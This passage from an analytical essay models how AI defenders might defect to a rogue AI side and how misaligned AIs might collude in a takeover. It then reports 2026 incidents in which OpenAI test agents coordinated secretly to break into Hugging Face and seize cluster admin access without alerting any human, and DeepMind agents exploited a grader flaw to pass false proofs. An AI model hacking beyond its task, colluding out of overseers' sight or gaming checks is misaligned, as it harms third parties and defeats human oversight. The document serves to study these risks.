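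Experiments with students playing for a few euros are weak evidence about AI systems fighting over the future, and an AI might well accept 135 tokens instead of gambling on 112.5. The experiments are better evidence about the people who own the defenders. Real allies also keep their promises more often than these results suggest, and a treaty usually has stronger backing than a button press in a laboratory. Bloch cites an early study in which only 27% of allied states honoured their commitments, but later work that accounted for the treaties' exact terms put the figure nearer 75%.

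### Why distrust can also make allies try harder

Niou and Zeigler reach almost the opposite conclusion in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*. In their model, allies who distrust each other commit more to the war, leave less of the fighting to their partners, and win more often. The weaker ally must commit a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. Some rivalry can leave allies better off, so a state may rationally prefer a risky partnership with an enemy to a safer one with a friend.

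Unlike Ke and colleagues, they start by assuming that victorious allies divide what they capture in proportion to what each contributed, and that the prize is the resources the contestants did not turn into weapons, so it shrinks as they arm. Suppose each of three players owns a third of all resources. Even without rivalry between the allies, two players who ally beat the third only 44.4% of the time. Each ally nets 12.3% of all resources on average, compared with 11.1% if all three fight separately.

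The most important assumption in these models is how the allies divide the spoils. In Ke and colleagues' model, the allies' final fight starts afresh, so effort spent against the enemy gives an ally no advantage in it. In Niou and Zeigler's model, an ally's effort in the war also strengthens its claim against its partner. Distrust between allies therefore adds to the war effort, because arming against the enemy also arms each ally against the other.

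There is also a worse possibility for the aligned side, in which whatever an ally uses against the enemy is missing from the later fight. Bloch lists the division of fixed resources between successive contests among the open questions, but a simple case is easy to solve. Let two allies own 45 units each and the rogue side 10, with m = 1 in both fights. The prize is so valuable that nobody saves units for their own sake, but units used in the first fight are lost. If the allies commit a and b units, the first ally's chance of ending up with everything is:

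(a + b)/(a + b + 10) × (45 − a)/(90 − a − b)

The first fraction is the alliance's chance of beating the rogue side. The second is the first ally's chance of then beating its partner with the units it has left. Each ally does best by committing 10.8 units against the rogue side and keeping the other 34.2 for the fight with its partner. The rogue side has no later fight to prepare for, so it commits everything. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of equal allies.

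| Who owns the 90 units | Units committed | Aligned side's chance against 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, or allies bound to share | 90 | 90.0% |
| Two rivals with 45 each | 21.6 | 68.4% |
| Five rivals with 18 each | 10.0 | 50.0% |
| Ten rivals with 9 each | 5.9 | 37.0% |

When five rival owners share the defence, a nine-to-one advantage becomes an even fight, even though every defender is loyal. Each owner has a reason to keep most of its compute for itself. The figures for independent lineages don't include this drawback of diversity, which applies if rival owners run the lineages.

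The right model depends on what happens to resources after they are used. Chips generally survive a cyber conflict, and a defender that seizes the rogue side's machines can keep them, which favours Niou and Zeigler's conclusion. A secret security flaw is more like ammunition, because using it once may reveal it to everyone, including an ally. Owners who distrust each other might therefore commit their chips freely but hold back their best attacks, which a model that counts only compute would not capture.

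### Coalitions that can expel their members

In the models so far, allies stay together until they have beaten the enemy. In others, a coalition can turn on one of its members at any time. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies societies in which nobody can make binding political promises. A ruling coalition must be powerful enough to defeat any rival coalition. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no group inside it is both able and willing to throw out the rest.

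Under a simple majority rule, whoever holds more than half of the current members' power can remove the others. A coalition of two is therefore almost never self-enforcing, because the stronger member can remove the weaker. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) explains that coalitions of three or more can be self-enforcing, and so predicts that three-person juntas will be more common than two-person ones.

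Suppose three members have power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third. But the stronger of those two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join, and all three stay.

If a fourth player with power of 10 enters, the first three can expel it, because they have 12 between them and can trust each other afterwards. The newcomer cannot find a partner, because it could then expel anyone who joined it. Being the strongest player is therefore no protection, and can give the others a reason to unite.

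By the same reasoning, the rogue side in the 90:10 contest can end up in the ruling coalition while the strongest defender is left out. Suppose three defenders hold 31, 30 and 29 units, the rogue side holds 10, and all four care only about their own share of the prize. If the winning coalition divides the prize in proportion to power, its members want the smallest coalition that can win and then hold together. That coalition is the two weaker defenders and the rogue side, with 69 units. The defender with 30 units gets 43.5% of the prize in this coalition, compared with 33.3% if the three defenders had stayed together.

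This depends on the strong assumptions that the larger force always wins, that the winners lose nothing by expelling somebody, and that the defenders do not mind who rules with them. If either of the two weaker defenders cared enough about keeping the rogue side out, the deal would fail. Still, the example shows that a small rogue side can be valuable to the defenders as a partner against each other, which a count of compute shares would not show. Equal shares are no safer, because if the three defenders held exactly 30 units each, any two could expel the third and neither would then be strong enough to expel the other.

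### Whether rival AIs would hold together

The alliance puzzle also applies to the rogue side if it consists of several AIs with different aims. Suppose the aligned side has a single owner with 90 units, and two rival rogue AIs hold 5 each. If units used in the first fight are lost, each rogue AI commits only about 2.4 of its 5 units, and their combined chance of winning falls from 10% to 5.1%. The same distrust between two equal owners on the aligned side raised the rogue side's chance from 10% to 31.6%. Distrust therefore lowers the chance of winning by far more percentage points for the side that is ahead.

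K. Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI as many separate systems rather than one agent, relies on this kind of distrust in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022). He argues that collusion among diverse systems is fragile. Developers can have several systems do the same task or check each other's work. They can also train the systems differently, limit what they communicate and remember, and reward some for exposing faults in others. A plot that depends on every system staying silent then fails if one of them reports it.

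Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that schemes of this kind stop working once the AIs are capable enough. People cannot see each other's intentions, but an AI might be able to predict whether another AI would keep a bargain by reasoning about its code. A group of such systems could then act as a single agent, even if their developers had set them up as opponents.

In the two-stage contest, Drexler expects rival AIs to be allies unable to avoid fighting each other later, while Yudkowsky expects them to merge. Their chance of beating an equally free-spending enemy is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second. In the laboratory, promises did not stop people from fighting, which supports Drexler if AIs can only make promises. The results have little bearing on bargains that both sides can verify. Copies of one model would find such bargains easiest, and models from different companies make similar mistakes,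 so they may be less diverse than their labels suggest.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that AIs misaligned with each other as well as with humans would still ally against the humans. The alliance puzzle seems to count against this only if each AI could fight for the prize alone, because it would then net 0.111V as a separate contestant but 0.03V as one of two allies who expect to fight each other. A misaligned AI that its operators would retrain or shut down as soon as they understood its aims may expect nothing from either staying loyal or acting alone, in which case it would do better in an alliance that nets it 0.03V.

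The strength of Ruthenis's case therefore depends on what each AI can expect without the alliance. Self-enforcing coalitions add a difficulty, because the weaker of two rogue AIs should expect the stronger to remove it once the humans have lost. The weaker AI would need a guarantee, or a third AI of suitable strength, to have good reason to join. An AI that expected humans to treat it reasonably well would need an even better offer, and might gain more by reporting the plot.

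One possible guarantee is a merger. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a scenario in which two misaligned models merge their interests instead of competing. The scenario isn't evidence that AIs could do this, but it shows that they would need a way to divide the prize in advance that neither could later undo. If they had one, a modeller should add their compute together and treat them as a single opponent. Otherwise, the sum would overstate what they would commit against the humans, at least where resources used in that fight couldn't later be used against each other.

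## Modelling defenders who choose to switch during the conflict

Rival owners hold back compute because they are planning for the next fight, while a defender that can switch sides decides whether to stay loyal based on the odds in the current one. Each defender that leaves changes those odds for the defenders that remain.

### When switching pays

Four payoffs are enough to describe the choice. A defender that stays gets a if the aligned side wins and u if the rogue side wins. A defender that switches gets r if the rogue side wins and suffers a punishment c if the aligned side wins. Let q be the rogue side's chance of winning, and suppose that one defender is too small to affect it. The expected payoffs are then:

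Stay: (1 − q)a + qu

Switch: qr − (1 − q)c

As long as r is greater than u, switching is better when:

q > (a + c) / (a + c + r − u)

With a = 1, c = 1, r = 3 and u = 0, the threshold is 2/5, so the defender switches once it estimates that the rogue side has more than a 40% chance of winning. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| No punishment (c = 0) | 25.0% |
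| Double punishment (c = 2) | 50.0% |
| Double reward for loyalty (a = 2) | 50.0% |
| Rogue side offers more (r = 8) | 20.0% |
| Rogue side punishes the loyal (u = −3) | 25.0% |
| Rogue side treats everyone alike (u = 3) | Never switches |

Only the difference between r and u matters, so the rogue side can recruit by threatening defenders who stay loyal as well as by rewarding those who switch. Defenders must also believe these threats and promises. If a defender sees a 50% chance of receiving the promised 3, r is worth 1.5 and the threshold rises from 40% to 57.1%.

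The threshold is the rogue side's chance of winning, which can differ from its share of the compute. Under the ratio formula, the rogue side needs 40% of the compute to have a 40% chance of winning at m = 1, 44.9% at m = 2 and 47.5% at m = 4. In a very decisive contest, most defenders would therefore stay until the two sides had nearly equal compute, and then many would want to leave at about the same time.

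Some defenders may be able to stand aside instead. If standing aside is worth 0.7 whoever wins, a defender with the original payoffs stays while q is below 30%, stands aside between 30% and 42.5%, and switches above that. If it is worth only 0.5, standing aside is never the best choice. When standing aside is worth enough, some defenders who would have switched stand aside instead, which does much less damage to a side that is far ahead, but defenders also start leaving at a lower q.

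### How one departure leads to the next

Suppose nine lineages each run on 10% of the compute, the rogue side has the other 10%, and m = 1. The lineages' thresholds are 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and a lineage switches as soon as the rogue side's chance of winning reaches its threshold. The first lineage switches immediately, which raises the rogue side's share of compute, and therefore its chance of winning, to 20%. The second lineage then switches, which raises both to 30%, so the third switches too. This continues until the aligned side has no compute left.

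If the lowest threshold rises from 10% to 15%, no lineage switches, because the rogue side's chance of winning is still 10%, which is below every threshold.

| Thresholds of the nine lineages | Average | Lineages that switch | Aligned side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, … 90% | 50.0% | 9 | 0% |
| 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, … 90% | 50.6% | 0 | 90% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 50%, … 90% | 50.6% | 3 | 60% |
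| All 15% | 15.0% | 0 | 90% |

The average threshold is a poor basis for forecasting these outcomes. The first three groups are almost equally loyal on average, yet the aligned side's chance of winning ranges from 0% to 90%. The fourth group is far less loyal than the first but stays with the aligned side, although all of it would leave at once if the rogue side gained another 5% of the compute. A modeller who thinks the lowest threshold is equally likely to be 10% or 15% could report a 45% chance of winning, but it would be better to report both outcomes, because the chance is not close to 45% in either case.

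The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using riots as an example. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) restates it. In a crowd of 100 people, one person will riot alone, one will join if one other person is rioting, one if two others are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If we replace the person who needs one other rioter with someone who needs two, only the first person riots.

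Macy and Evtushenko then made individual choices slightly random, so that people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it is. This made crowds easier to predict, contrary to what they expected, because a few stray choices can keep a cascade going when the gap to the next threshold is small. In one of their versions, a person with threshold T joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L))) when L percent of the crowd is already taking part. By this formula, in the group whose lowest threshold is 15%, the lineage with that threshold has a 27% chance of switching at the first step, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine does. A margin of five points is therefore poor protection if defenders' choices are partly random.

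Higher decisiveness helps the aligned side here. At m = 2, a rogue side with 10% of the compute has only a 1.2% chance of winning, so none of the lineages in the first group switches. But if intruders capture the two most loyal lineages, the rogue side has 30% of the compute and a 15.5% chance, which is enough to start a cascade in which the other seven lineages all switch. If the intruders had captured the two least loyal lineages instead, the lowest remaining threshold would be 30% and the rest would stay. The most loyal defenders may therefore need the best protection against hacking, since the least loyal ones might have switched anyway.

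Defenders may also act on what they expect others to do. Suppose all nine lineages have a threshold of 40%, with the rogue side at 10% and m = 1. If each expects the rest to stay, it sees a 10% chance of a rogue victory and stays too. If each expects the other eight to switch, it sees a 90% chance and switches too. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a convincing rumour could make the whole group switch.

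Armies show something similar. In *Until the Bitter End?*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) argue that soldiers want to fight if enough of their comrades will, and that they use surrenders in recent battles to judge whether that is likely. Using data on conventional battles in interstate wars from 1939 to 2011, the paper found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender if others in their army, or in another army facing the same enemy, had recently done so. The pattern remained after accounting for military effectiveness and expected losses. Mass surrender was unlikely where there was no recent precedent.

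Surrender usually takes soldiers out of a war without adding them to the other army, so it is better evidence about idling than about switching. It does suggest that news of the first AI defender publicly changing sides could do more damage than the transfer of its compute. Better communication would not necessarily help, because soldiers who can see each other are reassured when their comrades fight but also find out sooner when their comrades run.

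### How armed groups keep their fighters

Civil wars are the closest human parallel, because their fighters often have a realistic chance to join the other side. In *Recruitment and Allegiance*, Gates (2002) combined a contest model with the economics of employment and concluded that geography, ethnicity and ideology affect who joins a rebel group, who defects from it and how well it fights.

Gates and Nordås (2014) develop the model further in *Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups*. A leader must make joining worth at least as much to a recruit as staying out, and must make obeying worth more than disobeying, given the rewards, the punishments and how well the leader can see what fighters do. The rewards can include money, belonging to the group or fighting for a cause. Leaders need to monitor fighters less when the fighters have fully internalized the group's rules.

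Surveillance can be added to the turncoat's rule. Let p be the chance that a victorious aligned side finds out who betrayed it. An undetected turncoat gets the same reward as a loyal defender, so the threshold becomes:

p(a + c) / (p(a + c) + r − u)

With the original payoffs, the threshold is 40% if detection is certain, 25% if the probability of detection, p, is one half, and 6.3% if p is one tenth. Poor monitoring can therefore undo the effect of a severe punishment.

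Switching can also undo the advantage of size. In *Combatant recruitment and the outcome of war*, Mahmud and Vargas model a larger army as more powerful but less able to monitor its members, who may desert and join the enemy. The temptation is greater for fighters further from the leadership. Suppose the aligned side doubles its compute but not its monitoring, so that p halves. At m = 1, doubling compute halves the rogue side's odds of winning, but halving p also halves the odds at which a defender switches. With 60 units against 20 and p at one half, the rogue side's chance of winning and the threshold for switching are both 25%. With 120 against 20 and p at one quarter, both are 14.3%, so the extra 60 units give the aligned side no additional margin. At m = 2 they would, because the rogue side's odds would fall to a quarter of their previous value.

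Some fighters also care who wins, whichever side they are on. Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models a third party that has a favourite but also wants to be on the winning side, and finds that coalitions can be unstable as a war goes on. The turncoat's rule gives one reason. Let v be the value a defender places on an aligned victory in itself, and w the value of ending up on the winning side. If the defender's choice can't affect the outcome, it gets v from an aligned victory whether it stays or leaves, so only w affects its decision. The threshold is then 50%, however much the defender wants the aligned side to win.

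Local conditions can matter more than the state of the whole war. Kalyvas (2008), in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, argues that whether people fight against their own ethnic group depends mainly on which side controls their territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used there. Control can lead even people who were initially hostile to collaborate. Defection also tends to need an organisation that wants recruits and can use them. For an AI defender, the equivalent of territory is probably the data centre, its power and its network. If the rogue side has seized those, the aligned side's threats and promises have little effect there, so a modeller should use a different switching threshold for each site. Cutting off defenders' contact with the rogue side could also prevent some switching.

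*True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) uses a 2008 survey of former combatants in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas could leave the war through a government programme or join the right-wing paramilitaries. The sample had 506 guerrillas who had left the war, 27 who had changed sides, and 49 whom the army had captured and who were used to represent those who stayed.

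Guerrillas who had joined for ideological reasons were nearly 85% less likely to change sides than the others. Those who had joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely to switch. Neither motive clearly affected the chance of leaving the war altogether. Military pressure made ideological recruits even less likely to switch and economic recruits even more likely to. Political training seemed to keep economic recruits loyal. But ideological recruits were more likely to leave or switch if their unit stole from the peasants it claimed to represent.

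The difference between believers and mercenaries is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because there were only 27 switchers. Some of the risk ratios for combinations of motive and experience are in the hundreds of thousands, which suggests that some combinations had almost no cases. The survey also relied on people's memories of why they had joined.

The Colombian government's programme gave fighters a safe way out in exchange for information, and far more of the sample took it than changed sides. In *A model of desertion*, Castillo (2017) analyses how an armed group's leaders choose rewards and enforcement when an outsider pays their fighters to leave. AI defenders might have no such way out. If they can only obey or join the rogue side, a modeller shouldn't assume that most of those that leave will become inactive.

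### Combat equations with changing loyalties

Threshold models show who leaves and in what order, but they omit the fighting. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) includes both. Two forces, Blue and Red, compete for control of a population. A fraction S supports Blue and the rest supports Red. Each force fights better where people support it, and whatever one force loses, the other gains.

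Two ratios decide the outcome. The first, r_S, measures how effectively Blue frees areas that support it, divided by how effectively Red subdues them. The second, r_C, is the same ratio for Red in the areas that support Red. If loyalties never change:

Blue wins if S / (1 − S) > r_C

Red wins if (1 − S) / S > r_S

Otherwise there is a stalemate. As long as both forces start with a foothold among their own supporters, their initial sizes make no difference. A force can avoid defeat by fighting well among its own supporters, but to win it must also be effective in hostile areas.

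Suppose both ratios are 2. Blue wins outright if more than two-thirds of people support it and loses if fewer than one-third do. In between, the equations give Blue control of a fraction 3S − 1 of the population, where S is the fraction that supports it, so 60% support leads to 80% control.

Atkinson and colleagues then let people favour whichever side seems to be winning. If B is the fraction that Blue controls, their equation for the change in support simplifies to:

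S′ = α(B − S)

Here α is the speed at which people change allegiance, and support now follows control. Assume that loyalties change more slowly than territory. With 60% support and 80% control, Blue gains supporters until it passes two-thirds, and then it takes everything. With 49% support it controls only 47%, so it loses supporters until Red takes everything. The stalemate is still an equilibrium, but any small disturbance ends it.

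When this model is applied to AI systems, machines take the place of territory and the defenders' allegiances take the place of popular support. Systems on the rogue side can also desert in these equations, which the nine-lineage example left out. If the two sides are equally effective and allegiance follows success, a 90:10 lead should grow. The aligned side would benefit only if it was willing to accept systems that had recently fought against it and those systems believed it would treat them well.

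Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test the model. In June 2011 they applied the version with fixed loyalties to Libya and judged a long stalemate the most likely outcome, given the help NATO was then providing. The rebels took Tripoli that August. One wrong forecast proves little, but this kind of error is to be expected from a model in which nobody changes sides.

### Where AI systems differ from soldiers

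A single soldier who deserts has little effect on who wins a war. But if copies of one AI model reason alike, each copy can treat its own decision as evidence of what the other copies will do. It would then in effect be choosing for all of them, and the assumption that one defender can't affect the odds would no longer hold.

Suppose a lineage runs on a fraction L of all compute and m = 1. By switching, it raises the rogue side's chance from q to q + L. With the original payoffs, the threshold falls from 40% to:

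(2 − 4L) / 5

A lineage with 10% of the compute switches when the rogue side's chance of winning is above 32%. A lineage with more than 37.5% of the compute would switch even if the rogue side had only a 10% chance, because adding its own compute would make that side strong enough to join.

Deciding together can also make a lineage more loyal. In the example based on Powell's model, a defender's wish for an aligned victory had no effect because its own choice made no difference. For a whole lineage, the choice does make a difference, and the threshold becomes:

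1/2 + (L/2)(v/w − 1)

Acting together strengthens the effect of whatever aims the copies in a lineage share. A lineage with 10% of the compute has a threshold of 70% if it cares five times as much about an aligned victory as about being on the winning side, and 45% if it cares only about being on the winning side.

Operators who still control the machines can restore a defender that has changed sides to an earlier saved state, which no general can do with a soldier. This recovers the compute, but the restored copy has the same weights and will probably make the same choice in the same situation. To prevent that, the operators would have to change the situation or retrain the model.

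Armed groups also do something like retraining. According to *Membership matters*, rebel groups that rely on forced recruits keep their members at least as well as volunteer groups do, because recruits gradually come to accept the group's norms. Training changes an AI model more directly, but operators can't easily tell whether it has changed the model's aims or only its behaviour.

The possibility of retraining also affects a defender's choice beforehand. If a misaligned defender expects its operators to replace its aims whether it serves them well or betrays them and fails, then a and c are both zero, and so is its threshold. It would join any rogue side that had some chance of winning.

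Punishment is hard to define for an AI. Gates and Nordås point out that some human fighters would rather die than lose their honour or betray their faith. An AI might not mind deletion if other copies with the same aims survived, or it might mind retraining much more than deletion. A modeller who assumes that shutting down turncoats will deter others is guessing what the system values.

### Paying defenders to stay

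If a misaligned AI has nothing to lose, one remedy is to give it something to lose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends paying AIs for their work and training them to prefer a likely small payment to a less likely large one.

Without that preference, payment would cost far too much. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought therefore wants each extra dollar to matter less to the AI than the last, according to the formula:

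Utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. At α = 0.01, it values $1,000 almost exactly as much as the whole universe.

Suppose such an AI sees a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. Forethought calculates that an offer worth about $394 today would be enough, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. More generally, if q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds and π the chance of payment, the necessary offer is:

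−(1/α) × ln(1 − q/π)

If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough. At 50.1%, it would take $622, and at 50% or below, no amount would work.

A less extreme version would still be affordable. At α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more than that. It recommends paying every running copy, because copies may not care about money paid to other copies. At 10 cents a day each, a million copies would cost $100,000 a day.

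The AI also has reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed, because an apparent opportunity might be a test. In the turncoat's rule, if a defender thinks that a fraction t of such opportunities are tests, in which switching always leads to punishment, its threshold for switching is divided by 1 − t. At t = 50%, the 40% threshold becomes 80%, and from t = 60% upwards the defender never switches. But tests have to look real, and operators can fake a stolen password much more easily than a world war, so tests may deter switching least in the conflicts where deterrence matters most.

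Forethought acknowledges several weaknesses. An AI that is almost certain of winning can't be bought, so the method suits systems still unsure of their strength. Training could also make an AI so risk-averse that it might take a near-certain chance to steal $10 instead of working for a larger but less certain wage. A risk-averse AI might also disobey an order that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe it cared about. This would be a serious drawback in a defender, since fighting a war involves many such orders.

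The main doubt is whether risk aversion would last outside training. Developers can offer an AI real gambles for hundreds or thousands of dollars, but not a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones, though those stakes were hypothetical. An AI that already had large ambitions could also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real opportunity.

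Developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it can't easily check whether an offer is real, and both developers and users are likely to make fake ones. Forethought mainly proposes paying AIs repeatedly and in public, so that the evidence an AI finds is true. It also suggests channels that are never used for fake offers, charitable trusts with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and perhaps a legal right for AIs to own property and make contracts. Promises of small payments are easier to believe, because an AI can see that humans could easily afford them.

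A rogue side could make offers too. Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that a rival bidder will pay anything, it will turn down the rival even if the rival offers it the universe. That is an advantage over the Colombian recruits who joined for money, but it assumes that humans remain the more reliable payer.

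In a war, that depends on who is winning. Suppose each side promises enough to bring the AI's utility close to 1, and can pay only if it wins. Let h be the chance that a victorious aligned side keeps its promise and h′ the chance that a victorious rogue side does. With no other punishments or rewards, the AI switches when:

q > h / (h + h′)

If a defender trusts both sides equally, the threshold is 50%, compared with 25% for the original payoffs without punishment. If h is 90% and h′ is 50%, the threshold rises to 64.3%, and swapping the two values lowers it to 35.7%. Risk aversion stops the rogue side from attracting defenders with bigger offers, but it doesn't stop them from leaving once the rogue side looks likely enough to win. A trust fund would raise the threshold further if it could pay loyal defenders even if the aligned side lost, which would require keeping the money where the rogue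 side couldn't seize it.

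## What AI agents have done when other agents broke the rules

The payoffs in the turncoat's rule are guesses, because no AI defender has yet fought in a war where it could change sides. But some agents have seen others break the rules and had to choose whether to join in, object, tell a human or carry on with their own work. The two best-documented cases, both from 2026, are a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing and a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents cheated at mathematics.

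### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had met.

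OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent is told of one flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way around this found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents came to use the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

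The agents soon worked out how to produce the right code for any task. They also wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. When they worked together, they were mostly trying to fool this imaginary check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on July 11, when one agent showed that a break-in was possible, about 20% of the board's agents were taking part. By the afternoon, more than 90% were.

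The figure of over 90% refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have helped only briefly. About 58% of all 1,200 agents joined, so at most a third of the rest did. Some of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack or started after it had slowed.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a desire to help peers in 21.

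The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and a second avoided damaging Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

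No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach a human but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Agents also took risks for each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments and sometimes pressured them. The volunteers were usually agents that were running out of budget or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, then concluded that the sacrifice was "rational."

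Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of the free-riding that weakens alliances in the contest models. But the agents they observed had no prize to fight over afterwards, and nearly all were copies of one model. A modeller should probably assume that a rogue side made up of such copies would pool its efforts. The copies would still waste some effort, since the agents on the board sometimes overwrote each other's work or acted on bad predictions.

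Much of this evidence depends on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the agents' viewpoint, and they could not rule out that it had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The counts of motives are therefore much less certain than the finding that no agent told a human, which seems fairly safe because a report that reached OpenAI would probably have become known some other way.

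### Losing control of a research cluster

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in its test environment took administrator control of a cluster in the company's research cloud on July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. They also reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report also describes a separate test that day, in which a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

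OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but it is the closest known case to compute changing hands. The agents could control far more machines than they were running on, which supports measuring a defender's strength by what it can stop or redirect. The case is little evidence of how useful compute that changed sides would be to an enemy, because there was no enemy to receive it.

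The incident gives some idea of how quickly an owner recovers control. Agents first gained administrator access to the shared service on June 26. A security alert the next day led staff to the tests and the agents' improvised messaging, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept their access until July 5, when OpenAI took the service offline after their heavy traffic had made it crash.

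The response to the cluster takeover was much faster. An alert came on July 19, and early on July 20 staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the entire cluster. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

In the equations for the spread of capture, γ is the rate at which the aligned side wins back compute. OpenAI needed nine days in one case and about a day in the other, and in the slower case people had seen warning signs almost immediately. Setting γ from the speed of the monitoring software alone will therefore overestimate it. Restarting captured copies may also achieve less than the equations assume, because one agent can pick up access that another left behind, even if the two run different models.

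### The swarm in which a quarter objected

Google DeepMind's experiment began as a study of how agents collaborate. The company gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. It told them that their proofs must be genuine and that it would detect any attempt to bypass the checks. tbreak, a technology site, reports that all the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same weights and core instructions but different assigned mathematical personas.

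The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system put it in the library for everyone to study. The agents also had a channel for complaints, which they believed went to the organisers.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The system published that agent's false proofs in the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

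Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, gives the four groups into which the researchers sorted the agents:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others, complained or boycotted |
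| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

Of the 38% of agents that knew about the flaw, about 63% objected and 37% cheated. These groups overlap slightly because some agents that cheated also reported the flaw and suggested fixes.

The converts' reasoning resembles the turncoat's rule. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one convert that had watched others cheat without consequences and decided that the punishment threatened for all agents "now appears to be a bluff". Competition also encouraged cheating. Each problem belonged permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted answer, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to an agent that submitted a fake one.

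One objector examined the library, privately warned three other agents and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another tested the flaw without using it for credit, posted a warning to everyone, filed a report and quit. A third guessed that the researchers were testing the agents' honesty, and asked them to disqualify the cheats and reopen the problems.

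None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints while the experiment ran. The agents could not dispute a claim, remove a false proof or suspend the agent that had submitted it. The system kept publishing false proofs automatically and accepting each one as final, so a warning could not return a problem to the pool. Most agents did not learn of the flaw before the problems ran out.

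A boycott also helped the cheats by removing an honest competitor. In a conflict, a defender that stops work in protest is idle, so the 24% who objected do not automatically count as loyal strength. An objector would add to A only if it kept working or its warning caused someone else to act.

Letting agents sanction each other would have helped here, but turncoats would have that power too. If any single agent could suspend another, the 24 objectors in this swarm could have suspended the 14 cheats, but the cheats could also have suspended them. Requiring several agents to agree would favour the larger group, provided its members had noticed the problem in time.

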